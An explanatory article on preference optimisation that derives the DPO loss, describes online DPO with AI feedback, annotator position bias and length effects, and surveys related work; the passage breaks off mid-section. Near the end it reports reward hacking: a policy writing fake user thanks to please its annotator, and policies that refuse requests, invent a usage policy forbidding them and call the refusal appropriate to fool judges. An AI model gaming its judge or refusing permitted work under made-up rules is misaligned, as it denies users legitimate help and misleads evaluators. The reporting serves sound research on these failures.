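# Preference optimisation with fresh samples and without a reference model: online DPO and contrastive preference optimisation for translation

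## What are preference optimisation, DPO and its reference model?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each comparison has a prompt, two outputs and a label marking the better one, and training makes the better output more probable relative to the worse. One of the most popular methods is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Standard DPO needs a dataset of comparisons collected before training and a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model that serves as a baseline. Online DPO replaces the fixed dataset with outputs sampled from the model during training, often with another AI system as the judge. Other methods drop the reference model. An early example is contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which comes from machine translation, a field with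 its own automatic ways of scoring outputs.

### Policies and preference pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole output $y$ gives the probability of that output:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

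The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Seen this way the model is a probability distribution over outputs, and the literature, borrowing from reinforcement learning, calls it a policy. (Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, use the same definition for models that generate images.)

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so in practice everyone uses the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The resulting log-probabilities are large negative numbers. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) plotted average log-probabilities for summaries under the small model GPT-2 Large on a scale from −100 to −140, and even −100 corresponds to a probability of about $4\times10^{-44}$. A single log-probability means little on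 its own, but a gap of 2 between two outputs means that one is about seven times as probable as the other. Longer outputs tend to have lower log-probabilities because every extra token adds another negative term. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, call this length bias, and it matters for any method that compares raw log-probabilities.

Before any preference training, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer collects good outputs and minimises their average negative log-likelihood (NLL), $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. For translation, the good outputs are normally reference translations written by people. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, see two problems with SFT. Imitation ties the model's quality to that of its targets, and the loss has no term for outputs the model should avoid.

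Their example is a Chinese sentence about the Haitian politician Martelly. The human reference translation is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which leaves the abbreviation unexplained, while GPT-4's version spells out that the CEP is Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. Xu and colleagues consider GPT-4's translation better. Labelling it preferred ($y_w$, for "winner") and the human one rejected ($y_l$, for "loser") gives a preference pair. The rejected output need not be bad, only worse than the preferred one.

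### The Bradley-Terry model and the KL-regularised objective

A preference pair records which output won and nothing about by how much. To learn from many pairs one needs an assumption about how the labels arise, and DPO takes over the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives every output a hidden quality score, or reward, $r^*(x,y)$, and sets

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

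Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. An output whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. The model therefore allows for judges who sometimes pick the worse output, but not for judges who tend to pick A over B, B over C and C over A, since no set of rewards could produce that pattern. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

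Before DPO, the standard way to use such data was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The trainer first fits a separate reward model to the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the policy and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy shifts probability to outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is only accurate on the kind of text it was trained on, and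 without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, by algebra. For any reward $r$ the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Lambert proves this line by line in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The proof shows that, up to a constant, the objective is a KL divergence between the policy and the right-hand side, which is smallest when the two are equal. The normalising constant $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over every output the model could write, so the formula is hard to use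 directly.

The way out is to read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now substitute this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The troublesome term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the output, so it appears identically in both rewards and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities under two language models, which are easy to compute. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the observed labels gives the DPO loss:

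$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The same loss is easier to read after regrouping the four log-probabilities by model. Call $m_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ the policy margin and the same quantity under the reference model, $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference margin. Then

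$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\big]$$

This is also how the code that Lambert reproduces computes it, as one subtraction per model and then a subtraction of the results.

Suppose the starting model gives the preferred output a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40. The reference margin is then −2 and stays fixed during training. At the first step the policy is identical to the reference model, so the two margins cancel and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training raises the policy margin to +2, then with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.51. A policy margin of −1 would also lower the loss, because DPO measures improvement over the reference model, even though the policy would still give the rejected output the higher probability.

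The reference model also affects how much each pair contributes to the update. A gradient step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma(-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. This weight is large for pairs on which the policy has moved the wrong way relative to the reference model, and small for pairs it has already separated well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

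The form of the DPO loss creates two weaknesses. The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, so both can fall as long as the rejected one falls faster. Lambert describes this as one of DPO's core issues. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that there is no theoretical guarantee of how much a decrease in the loss raises the expected reward.

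In principle any model could serve as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT checkpoint, because in the basic recipe the pairs come from that model too. When the pairs come from an unknown model, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred outputs and use that as the reference, which narrows the mismatch between the reference and the model that produced the pairs. Xu and colleagues say that keeping a second model doubles memory use and processing time, but this overhead is partly avoidable. Lambert notes that computing the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset once, before training, and storing them halves peak memory use.

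### On-policy and online

DPO as first published is both off-policy and offline, and the two words are easy to run together. They concern different things. Training is on-policy when both outputs in a pair come from the policy as it stands at that step, and off-policy otherwise. It is online when someone or something judges new outputs while training is still going on, and offline when all the pairs and labels existed beforehand. Guo and colleagues define the two terms separately, although their formal condition for "online" already requires outputs from the current policy, so the definitions overlap more than the discussion around them suggests. They do add, as a side note, that online training can be off-policy. The common variants of DPO fall on the grid like this:

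| | Outputs from the current policy | Outputs from another model or an older checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| **Judging during training** | Fully online DPO; iterative DPO at the start of each round | Iterative DPO later in each round; asynchronous DPO |
| **Judging before training** | Self-generated data, first update only | Offline DPO; self-generated data after the first update |

Offline DPO often uses pairs that a different model wrote, and such text can be unlikely under the model being trained. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower log-probabilities to outputs of PaLM 2 S, a larger model, than to its own summaries.

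Generating the data with the starting model removes that initial mismatch. Meng and colleagues, for instance, sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them with an automatic ranker and kept the best and worst as a pair, in a single pass before training. They describe the result as "closer to an *on-policy* setting", which seems fair, though Guo and colleagues argue that such data is on-policy only until the first update, because after that the policy is no longer the model that generated it.

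In each round, iterative DPO samples a new batch of outputs from the latest policy, has them judged, and then trains on the whole batch. Papers disagree on whether this counts as online. Guo and colleagues class it as both online and on-policy, while Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, call batch-wise methods "only partially online". Lanchantin and colleagues probably have the clearest treatment, which uses a single number, $s$, for how many parameter updates pass between refreshes of the model that generates the outputs. Offline DPO has $s=\infty$, fully online DPO has $s=1$, and they also tried 5, 10 and 100. In their mathematics experiments, accuracy on the Math500 benchmark was 53.7% offline and 58.9% with a refresh only every 100 updates.

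Online but off-policy training is useful in practice because generating text and updating a model run best on separate hardware. If both run at once, the outputs that arrive for training are always slightly stale. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, trained this way and found that online DPO tolerated stale outputs better than the other losses they tried.

Other papers use "on-policy" more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts outputs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) applies the term to any response with non-trivial probability under the reference model, regardless of its source. A result about "on-policy data" can therefore concern anything from a true online run to a fixed dataset.

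### Fresh samples and no reference model are independent choices

Sampling afresh changes which pairs enter the loss, while dropping the reference model changes what the loss computes from each pair. In the simplest version without a reference model, the reference margin disappears, though the CPO and SimPO losses each add something to compensate. The online procedure of Guo and colleagues works with any differentiable loss on preference pairs, and a loss without a reference model can take pairs from any source, so a method can make either change, both or neither. Some of the runs by Lanchantin and colleagues take an intermediate approach, keeping a reference model but updating it along with the generator during training.

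Leaving out the reference model should save more computing resources in online training than offline. The reference log-probabilities can be stored in advance only if the outputs already exist. Online training generates outputs as it goes, so the reference model has to process each new pair as it arrives.

### Scoring translations

For chat models, the judge is usually a person, a trained reward model or an AI annotator (a language model prompted to pick the better of two outputs). Translation researchers have more specialised tools, which they use both to label training pairs and to evaluate the finished model.

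Lexical metrics, the oldest kind, compare the wording of a translation with that of a human reference translation. BLEU measures how many of the translation's short word sequences also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters. Both take little compute, but they give lower scores to correct translations that use different words from the reference.

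Neural metrics replace the matching with a trained model. COMET-22, trained on human ratings of earlier translations, encodes the source sentence, the translation and the human reference translation as vectors and predicts a quality score from them. Quality-estimation metrics leave out the human reference translation and score the translation against the source alone. CometKiwi, the standard example, is trained on the same ratings as COMET-22. XCOMET works with or without a human reference translation, and Xu and colleagues use it without one. To illustrate the task, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives a score of 25% to "I don't speak Spanish!" as a translation of the Italian for "We don't speak Italian".

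Quality estimation is attractive for preference training because it needs no human translation and can rank a machine's version above a person's, as in the Martelly example. It is less clear how far to trust it on single sentences. Lavie and colleagues report on the 2025 evaluation campaign of WMT, the main machine translation conference, which compared automatic scores with human ratings. Judges built on large language models were best at telling which translation *system* was better. On individual segments of text, chrF and two other baselines that use a human reference translation took the top places, ahead of trained metrics that had been strong in recent years. This matters because preference pairs depend on segment-level judgement. The organisers call the result surprising and ask for more analysis. They had deliberately picked difficult texts and a wide range of languages, so it may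 not carry over to easier material. WMT (2026) again assesses metrics with and without a reference translation in one task.

"Reference-free" has unrelated meanings in the SimPO and CPO papers. In the SimPO paper it describes a loss that uses no reference model, while in the CPO paper it describes a metric that uses no human reference translation. CPO involves both, because its loss has no reference model and metrics that need no human reference translation label most of its training pairs.

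## How does online DPO with AI feedback work, and what did it achieve?

Offline DPO trains a policy on outputs that the policy itself might never write. Guo and colleagues, who introduced online DPO with an AI annotator in 2024, attribute this to two gaps. Let $\rho$ be the model that wrote the outputs in the dataset, $\pi_{\theta_0}$ the policy before preference training, and $\pi_{\theta_t}$ the policy after $t$ updates. The first gap, between $\rho$ and $\pi_{\theta_0}$, exists from the start if another model wrote the data, and generating the dataset with $\pi_{\theta_0}$ removes it. The second gap, between $\pi_{\theta_0}$ and $\pi_{\theta_t}$, appears with the first update and tends to widen during training, so no choice of starting data can remove it.

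RLHF avoids part of this problem because its reinforcement learning phase samples from the current policy. But the reward model that scores those samples was usually trained on older outputs, and it often stays fixed while the policy changes, so the mismatch is now between the policy's outputs and the reward model's training data. Guo and colleagues see the same weakness in earlier attempts to make DPO online with a reward model. They propose online AI feedback (OAIF), which instead uses a general-purpose language model as the judge, with a prompt that describes a good output. Nobody has fitted such a model to the outputs of $\rho$, so it should be more reliable on text that $\rho$ would not have written.

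Human judges would also work in principle, but the method needs too many labels for them to supply. Each update in these experiments used 128 prompts, and the policy's behaviour changed visibly only after about 2,000 updates, or about 256,000 labelled pairs.

### One training step

OAIF needs a set of prompts, a starting model, an annotator and a loss. It ignores any outputs and labels that came with the prompts. Each step then runs as follows:

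1. Draw a prompt $x$.
2. Sample two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from the current policy $\pi_{\theta_t}$.
3. Ask the annotator which is better, once in each order, and average the two answers.
4. Compute the loss on the resulting preference pair and update the policy.

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks which places to visit in Paris. One sampled response recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises skipping Paris for the countryside. The annotator's prompt contains a description of a helpful response, the question and the two numbered responses, and ends with "Preferred Response=". The training code reads the probabilities that the annotator's next token is "1" or "2", with no written explanation beforehand, and rescales them to add up to one.

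The numbers from here on are invented to illustrate the method's arithmetic. Suppose the annotator gives the Notre-Dame response a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second. The average is 0.75, so Notre-Dame becomes the preferred output $y_w$ and the countryside response the rejected one $y_l$. If the second probability had been 0.05, the 0.90 would have reflected the order of the responses more than their text. The average would then have been 0.475, and the countryside response would have been preferred.

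Now the loss. Say training is well under way, and the policy assigns the two responses log-probabilities of −38 and −41, while the reference model assigns −40 and −40.5. The policy margin is 3, the reference margin is 0.5, and the gap between them, $g=m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is 2.5. Guo and colleagues tried three losses, each of which depends on the pair only through $g$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta g),\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(g-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{SLiC}}=\max(0,\,1-\beta g)$$

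With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss is about 0.58, and the update widens the gap further, though slightly less strongly than at the start of training. Identity policy optimisation (IPO) instead moves the gap towards a fixed target, which is 0.5 at the setting used here, $\beta=1$. The same pair is already past that target, so the update narrows its gap. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) widens the gap with constant strength until $\beta g$ reaches 1. With $\beta=0.002$, that requires a gap of 500, which two short summaries would hardly ever reach, so in practice the loss is linear in the gap.

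One technical choice keeps the update this simple. The parameters $\theta$ affect the loss directly, through the policy's log-probabilities, and also indirectly, because they determine which responses get sampled and labelled in the first place. The full gradient of the expected loss therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\;\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

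OAIF keeps only the first part of the gradient. It applies a "stop-gradient" to sampling and labelling, so the update treats the fresh pair as if it came from a fixed dataset. This avoids the noisy gradient estimates and extra value model that reinforcement learning often involves. Little of use seems lost, because the second part would make the policy favour responses with a low loss, which indicates a well-separated pair rather than a good response.

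### Position bias and the annotator's prompt

The prompt format and the double query come from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which compared human and AI labels for RLHF. Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries and measured how often an annotator still picked the same position, which meant the order had decided the answer. The largest PaLM 2 model (L) did so on 18% of pairs, the small one (S) on 21% and the extra-small one (XS) on 56%. In those cases L nearly always chose the summary that came first, while S and XS nearly always chose the second.

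Averaging the annotator's preferences over both response orders cancels a constant bias towards one position, but it can't show which response is better if the annotator judged only by position. When the annotator strongly favours whichever response comes second, the average is close to 0.5 and a small difference decides the label. This is probably more common in online training, where the two responses are sampled from the same policy for the same prompt and are often close in quality. Position bias is strongest in such cases, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

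The annotator's prompt acts as the reward function and needs to be debugged like one. In early runs on dialogue, the policy learned to write the user's next line, in which the user thanked it for being so helpful, and the annotator rewarded this. Guo and colleagues stopped it by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that such responses count as unhelpful. With a trained reward model, the same fix would have required new labels and another round of training.

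### What the human raters preferred

The policy in most of the experiments was PaLM 2-XS after supervised fine-tuning, and the annotator was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), giving helpful answers in dialogue (Helpfulness), and avoiding harmful ones (Harmlessness). Offline DPO trained on the human preference labels in the datasets for these tasks. Automatic evaluation used a different model, Gemini Pro, to lower the risk of scoring a policy highly just because it had learned its annotator's preferences. Gemini Pro and PaLM 2-L each agreed with human preferences about 70% of the time.

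For the main comparison, three human raters scored each response from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

| Task and loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Mean quality, online | Mean quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
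| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

These margins are large, though the samples may have been small. The first row exactly matches 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses, a total of 91 comparisons, although a multiple of 91 would also fit. Even with only 91 comparisons, chance would be very unlikely to produce 58 wins against 7 losses. Quality scores for the three loss functions were closer together online (3.84 to 3.95) than offline (2.93 to 3.46).

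Guo and colleagues also compared four systems on TL;DR. Raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and the rest were ties. RLAIF here is RLHF with a reward model trained on AI labels, in this case from the same PaLM 2-L.

With Gemini Pro as judge, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model rose at first, then dropped sharply around step 3,500. Online DPO overtook it only after about step 4,000 and kept improving through a run of some 12,000 steps. Offline DPO was therefore no worse early in training, and it failed later because it overfit a dataset it had already gone through in full. This collapse does not explain the human evaluation results, because the raters saw each method's best checkpoint.

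A later replication with open models also favoured online DPO. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B on the three tasks, with Qwen2-72B as annotator and GPT-4-Turbo as the final judge. Online DPO's win rate against the starting model was higher than offline DPO's by 11 percentage points on TL;DR, 8 on Helpfulness and 6 on Harmlessness, so the advantage isn't peculiar to PaLM 2. However, their offline arm also used human labels, so the replication shares the main weakness of the original design.

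### Longer responses, and what it costs to shorten them

Online DPO produced noticeably longer responses than the other methods, which could have inflated its scores, since both people and language models tend to favour longer responses. To check, Guo and colleagues sorted the TL;DR summaries from each method into six groups by length and compared average quality within each group. Online DPO had the highest average quality in every group. This is decent evidence that length doesn't fully explain its advantage, although summaries of similar length from two methods may be of different posts, and some posts are easier to summarise.

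The check covers only summaries, and the results for dialogue look worse. In the replication by He and colleagues, Helpfulness responses averaged 654 characters with online DPO and 275 with offline DPO, which they interpret as overoptimisation. On TL;DR the gap was much smaller (207 against 160), and on Harmlessness the online responses were shorter.

The trainer can control response length through the annotator's prompt. Guo and colleagues trained two more Helpfulness policies. For the first, they prompted the annotator to prefer the shorter response when quality was similar. For the second, they prompted it to choose the response that was both more helpful and shorter. Average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 with the first prompt and 40 with the second, without new labels or a new reward model.

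Quality also fell. Human raters gave the original policy 4.08, the "short" policy 3.72 and the "very short" policy 3.26, compared with 3.19 for the starting model. The "very short" policy lost nearly all the gains from preference training and scored below ordinary offline DPO (3.44). Part of the drop may reflect the raters' preference for long answers. Still, the experiment shows that rewording the prompt can change the policy greatly, even to the point where it barely improves on the starting model.

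### Fresh samples or better labels?

In the main comparison, the online policy trained on its own fresh outputs with labels from PaLM 2-L, while the offline policy trained on old outputs with human labels. A win for the online policy could therefore come from either the fresh outputs or the different labels.

Varying the size of the annotator gives the best clue. Guo and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with PaLM 2-XS and PaLM 2-S as annotators. The table shows their win rates for online DPO, as judged by Gemini Pro. The last two rows show Lee and colleagues' measurements of the same three annotators on summaries.

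| | Annotator XS | Annotator S | Annotator L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO against the starting model | 82.3% | 86.9% | 95.2% |
| Online DPO against offline DPO | 35.8% | 46.7% | 82.1% |
| Online DPO against RLAIF | 41.3% | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Online DPO against RLHF | 50.4% | 63.9% | 87.5% |
| Annotator agrees with human label | 62.7% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| Annotator keeps to one position after a swap | 56% | 21% | 18% |

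With the XS annotator, which is the same size as the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO in almost two thirds of comparisons. With the S annotator, which is larger than the policy, it still lost slightly more often than it won. Fresh samples alone did not make up for poor labels, and the main result depends on an annotator much stronger than the model being trained. Human raters scored the two methods almost equally, though, giving online DPO with the XS annotator 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46.

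Fresh samples may still have helped. The XS annotator disagreed with people on more than a third of pairs, yet a policy trained on its labels came out roughly even with RLHF on human labels. Separating the effect of freshness from that of the label source would require PaLM 2-L to relabel the old pairs for an offline run, or people to label the fresh ones. Guo and colleagues did neither. Lanchantin and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of freshness because they varied how often the generating model was refreshed.

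Human labels are also imperfect. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of these summary pairs. PaLM 2-L's 78% agreement looks as good as a human annotator's by that measure, but their test kept only pairs that people had labelled with confidence, which makes agreement easier.

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues kept the sampling the same but changed the judge. They ran online DPO with a fixed reward model, taken from their RLAIF baseline and trained on PaLM 2-L's labels for older outputs. This version beat RLAIF, so the DPO update did better than the reinforcement learning it replaced. But it won fewer than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with PaLM 2-L judging new outputs during training. They take this as support for their claim that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the trained model's outputs change.

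Staleness is only one possible explanation for the gap, because the reward model was probably also much smaller than PaLM 2-L. Guo and colleagues followed the training procedure of Lee and colleagues, who built all their reward models from PaLM 2-XS. The earlier paper by Lee and colleagues includes an experiment without this size difference. It used PaLM 2-XS as the source of feedback in both arms, either to label pairs for a reward model or to score each new summary directly during reinforcement learning. People preferred the policy trained with direct scoring 60% of the time. Querying the annotator live therefore seems to help even at equal size, but by much less than the gap that Guo and colleagues saw.

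The third test, on the Helpfulness task, reversed the usual arrangement by using an annotator (PaLM 2-XS) weaker than the policy (PaLM 2-S). Online DPO won 77.4% of comparisons against the starting model and 59.4% against offline DPO. With PaLM 2-L as annotator, these win rates were 92.2% and 89.3%. Guo and colleagues point out that choosing the better of two responses is easier than writing one, which is why a weak model can still help a stronger one.

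This seems to conflict with the TL;DR result, where the same weak annotator did worse than human labels. The task and the policy both differ, so either could explain the discrepancy. The result here may also reflect a preference for longer responses, since Gemini Pro was the only judge and Helpfulness is the task on which online DPO became so verbose in the replication. Weak annotators don't always suit online training. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that its own method, using a weak annotator, does consistently better offline than online, and attributes this to the offline pairs staying close to the annotator's training data.

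If a strong annotator accounts for much of the gain, fine-tuning on the annotator's own responses may be a more direct way to use it. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) studied the common recipe of fine-tuning on responses from GPT-3.5 and then running DPO with GPT-4 as the judge. The DPO stage raised win rates by more than 10 points for most base models. But simply fine-tuning on responses written by GPT-4 did as well or better, and adding AI feedback after that helped little. The improvement from DPO came mostly from using a judge that was stronger than the model that wrote the fine-tuning responses. Their DPO was offline, so the finding may not hold for online DPO, but the OAIF experiments lack the equivalent baseline of PaLM 2-XS fine-tuned on summaries written by PaLM 2-L.

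Guo and colleagues mention two further limits. The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, and nearly all the policies were very small. The benefit might shrink for larger models because better responses are harder to tell apart.

### When the policy is its own judge

When no stronger annotator exists, the policy can judge its own responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, published weeks before OAIF. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and graded them against a written list of criteria, giving each a score out of five. It graded every response three times, and the researchers averaged the scores and paired the best response with the worst. After a round of DPO on these pairs, the improved model generated and graded the next batch.

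Over two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The grades it gave also moved closer to human rankings, so the second round began with a better judge than the first. The gains did not extend to mathematics and logical reasoning, which suggests that the model was making better use of its existing knowledge.

Self-rewarding differs from OAIF partly in timing, since it refreshes the data once per round and OAIF does so at every step. More importantly, its judge changes along with the policy. The two may improve together, but there is no longer an outside check on the policy. Guo and colleagues object on practical grounds that when a policy judges itself, the annotator has to be the same size as the policy, while their results show how much a larger annotator helps.

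A compromise is to freeze the judge at the starting checkpoint. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge and the initial policy were the same PaLM 2-XS checkpoint, and people still preferred the trained policy's dialogue responses to the initial policy's 66% of the time.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation*, used another kind of judge, a preference model trained to compare two outputs. They proved that online IPO with such a judge amounts to self-play that leads the policy to a Nash equilibrium, where no other policy would win more than half of the comparisons against it. This equilibrium is still well defined when preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent.

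### AI annotators in 2025 and 2026

AI judges are now routine in preference training, though the training is often not online. For the Japanese model family LLM-jp-4, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt from the starting model, scoring them once with the open model gpt-oss-120b before training, and running DPO on the best and worst. Some research still uses the fully online design. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for example, trains with online DPO and, like Guo and colleagues, uses different models to annotate responses and to evaluate the result.

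Better models have not eliminated position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured it on a set of summaries and found almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a moderate amount in GPT-4o-mini and a strong bias towards the second position in Claude Haiku 4.5. Some trainers now discard doubtful pairs, whereas OAIF would average the judgements. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge evaluates every pair twice, and only the 307 of 382 pairs with consistent verdicts become preference pairs, 240 for DPO training and 67 for evaluation. Another change is to have the annotator score each response separately instead of choosing between two. He and colleagues found that ten language models all agreed with people more often this way. Scores also record how much better one response is, which OAIF discards when it turns 0.75 or 0.99 into the same label.

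Much of the judging of fresh samples during training has moved to reinforcement learning, with the same options for the judge. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) has a frozen copy of the starting model compare fresh samples in pairs, one criterion at a time, and uses each sample's win rate as its reward. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the current policy to judge pairs of its own attempts at programming tasks. Late in training, the policy agreed somewhat less with a stronger outside judge, but it kept improving. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) updates the judging criteria during training so that they can cover faults that emerge later.

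The main worry about using a live judge during training is that the policy can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses over thousands of steps. Kim and colleagues warn of this for any method that repeatedly queries the same annotator. *CroCo* (2026) uses it to explain why online DPO with a fixed reward model scored about the same as its baseline on Danish tasks, while offline DPO with the same reward model improved.

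*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then used reinforcement learning to train policies against those judges. When the judges gave a score straight away, the policies' training reward kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. gpt-oss-120b rated policies very highly if their judges reasoned before scoring, even though the two kinds of judge had performed similarly on a fixed test set.

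Those high-scoring policies turned out to be refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training, and gave an 8-billion-parameter model a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash in creative writing. Guo and colleagues' safeguard of using a separate evaluation model is therefore weaker than it seems, and their human ratings deserve more weight than their Gemini Pro scores.

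One remedy is to update the judge as well as the samples. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with another copy of Qwen3-8B as the grader and Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. The policy began to overoptimise against the unaided grader within a few hundred steps, and achieved only 8% of the improvement that training directly on the expert's scores would bring. Periodically retraining the grader on the expert's written comments about fresh stories raised this to around 80%, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training needed.

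## Why does training on fresh outputs help, and when does it not?

The OAIF comparison did not show how much of the gain came from fresh outputs and how much from a strong annotator. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, giving the online and offline policies the same preference information. They checked five possible explanations for the gap: fresh data covers more kinds of response, fresh data is of higher quality, the online method has a more accurate judge, the usual losses handle old data badly, or the models are too small. None of these explains the whole gap.

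### The same preference data, used online and offline

The experiments used four public datasets of human comparisons: Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and side-by-side chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human labels, then relabelled the data with it and treated the new labels as the truth. They trained the offline policies with IPO directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, they trained a much smaller "proxy" preference model (770 million parameters) on the same pairs and used it to label fresh samples during IPO training. The online policies therefore received no preference information beyond what was available to the offline ones.

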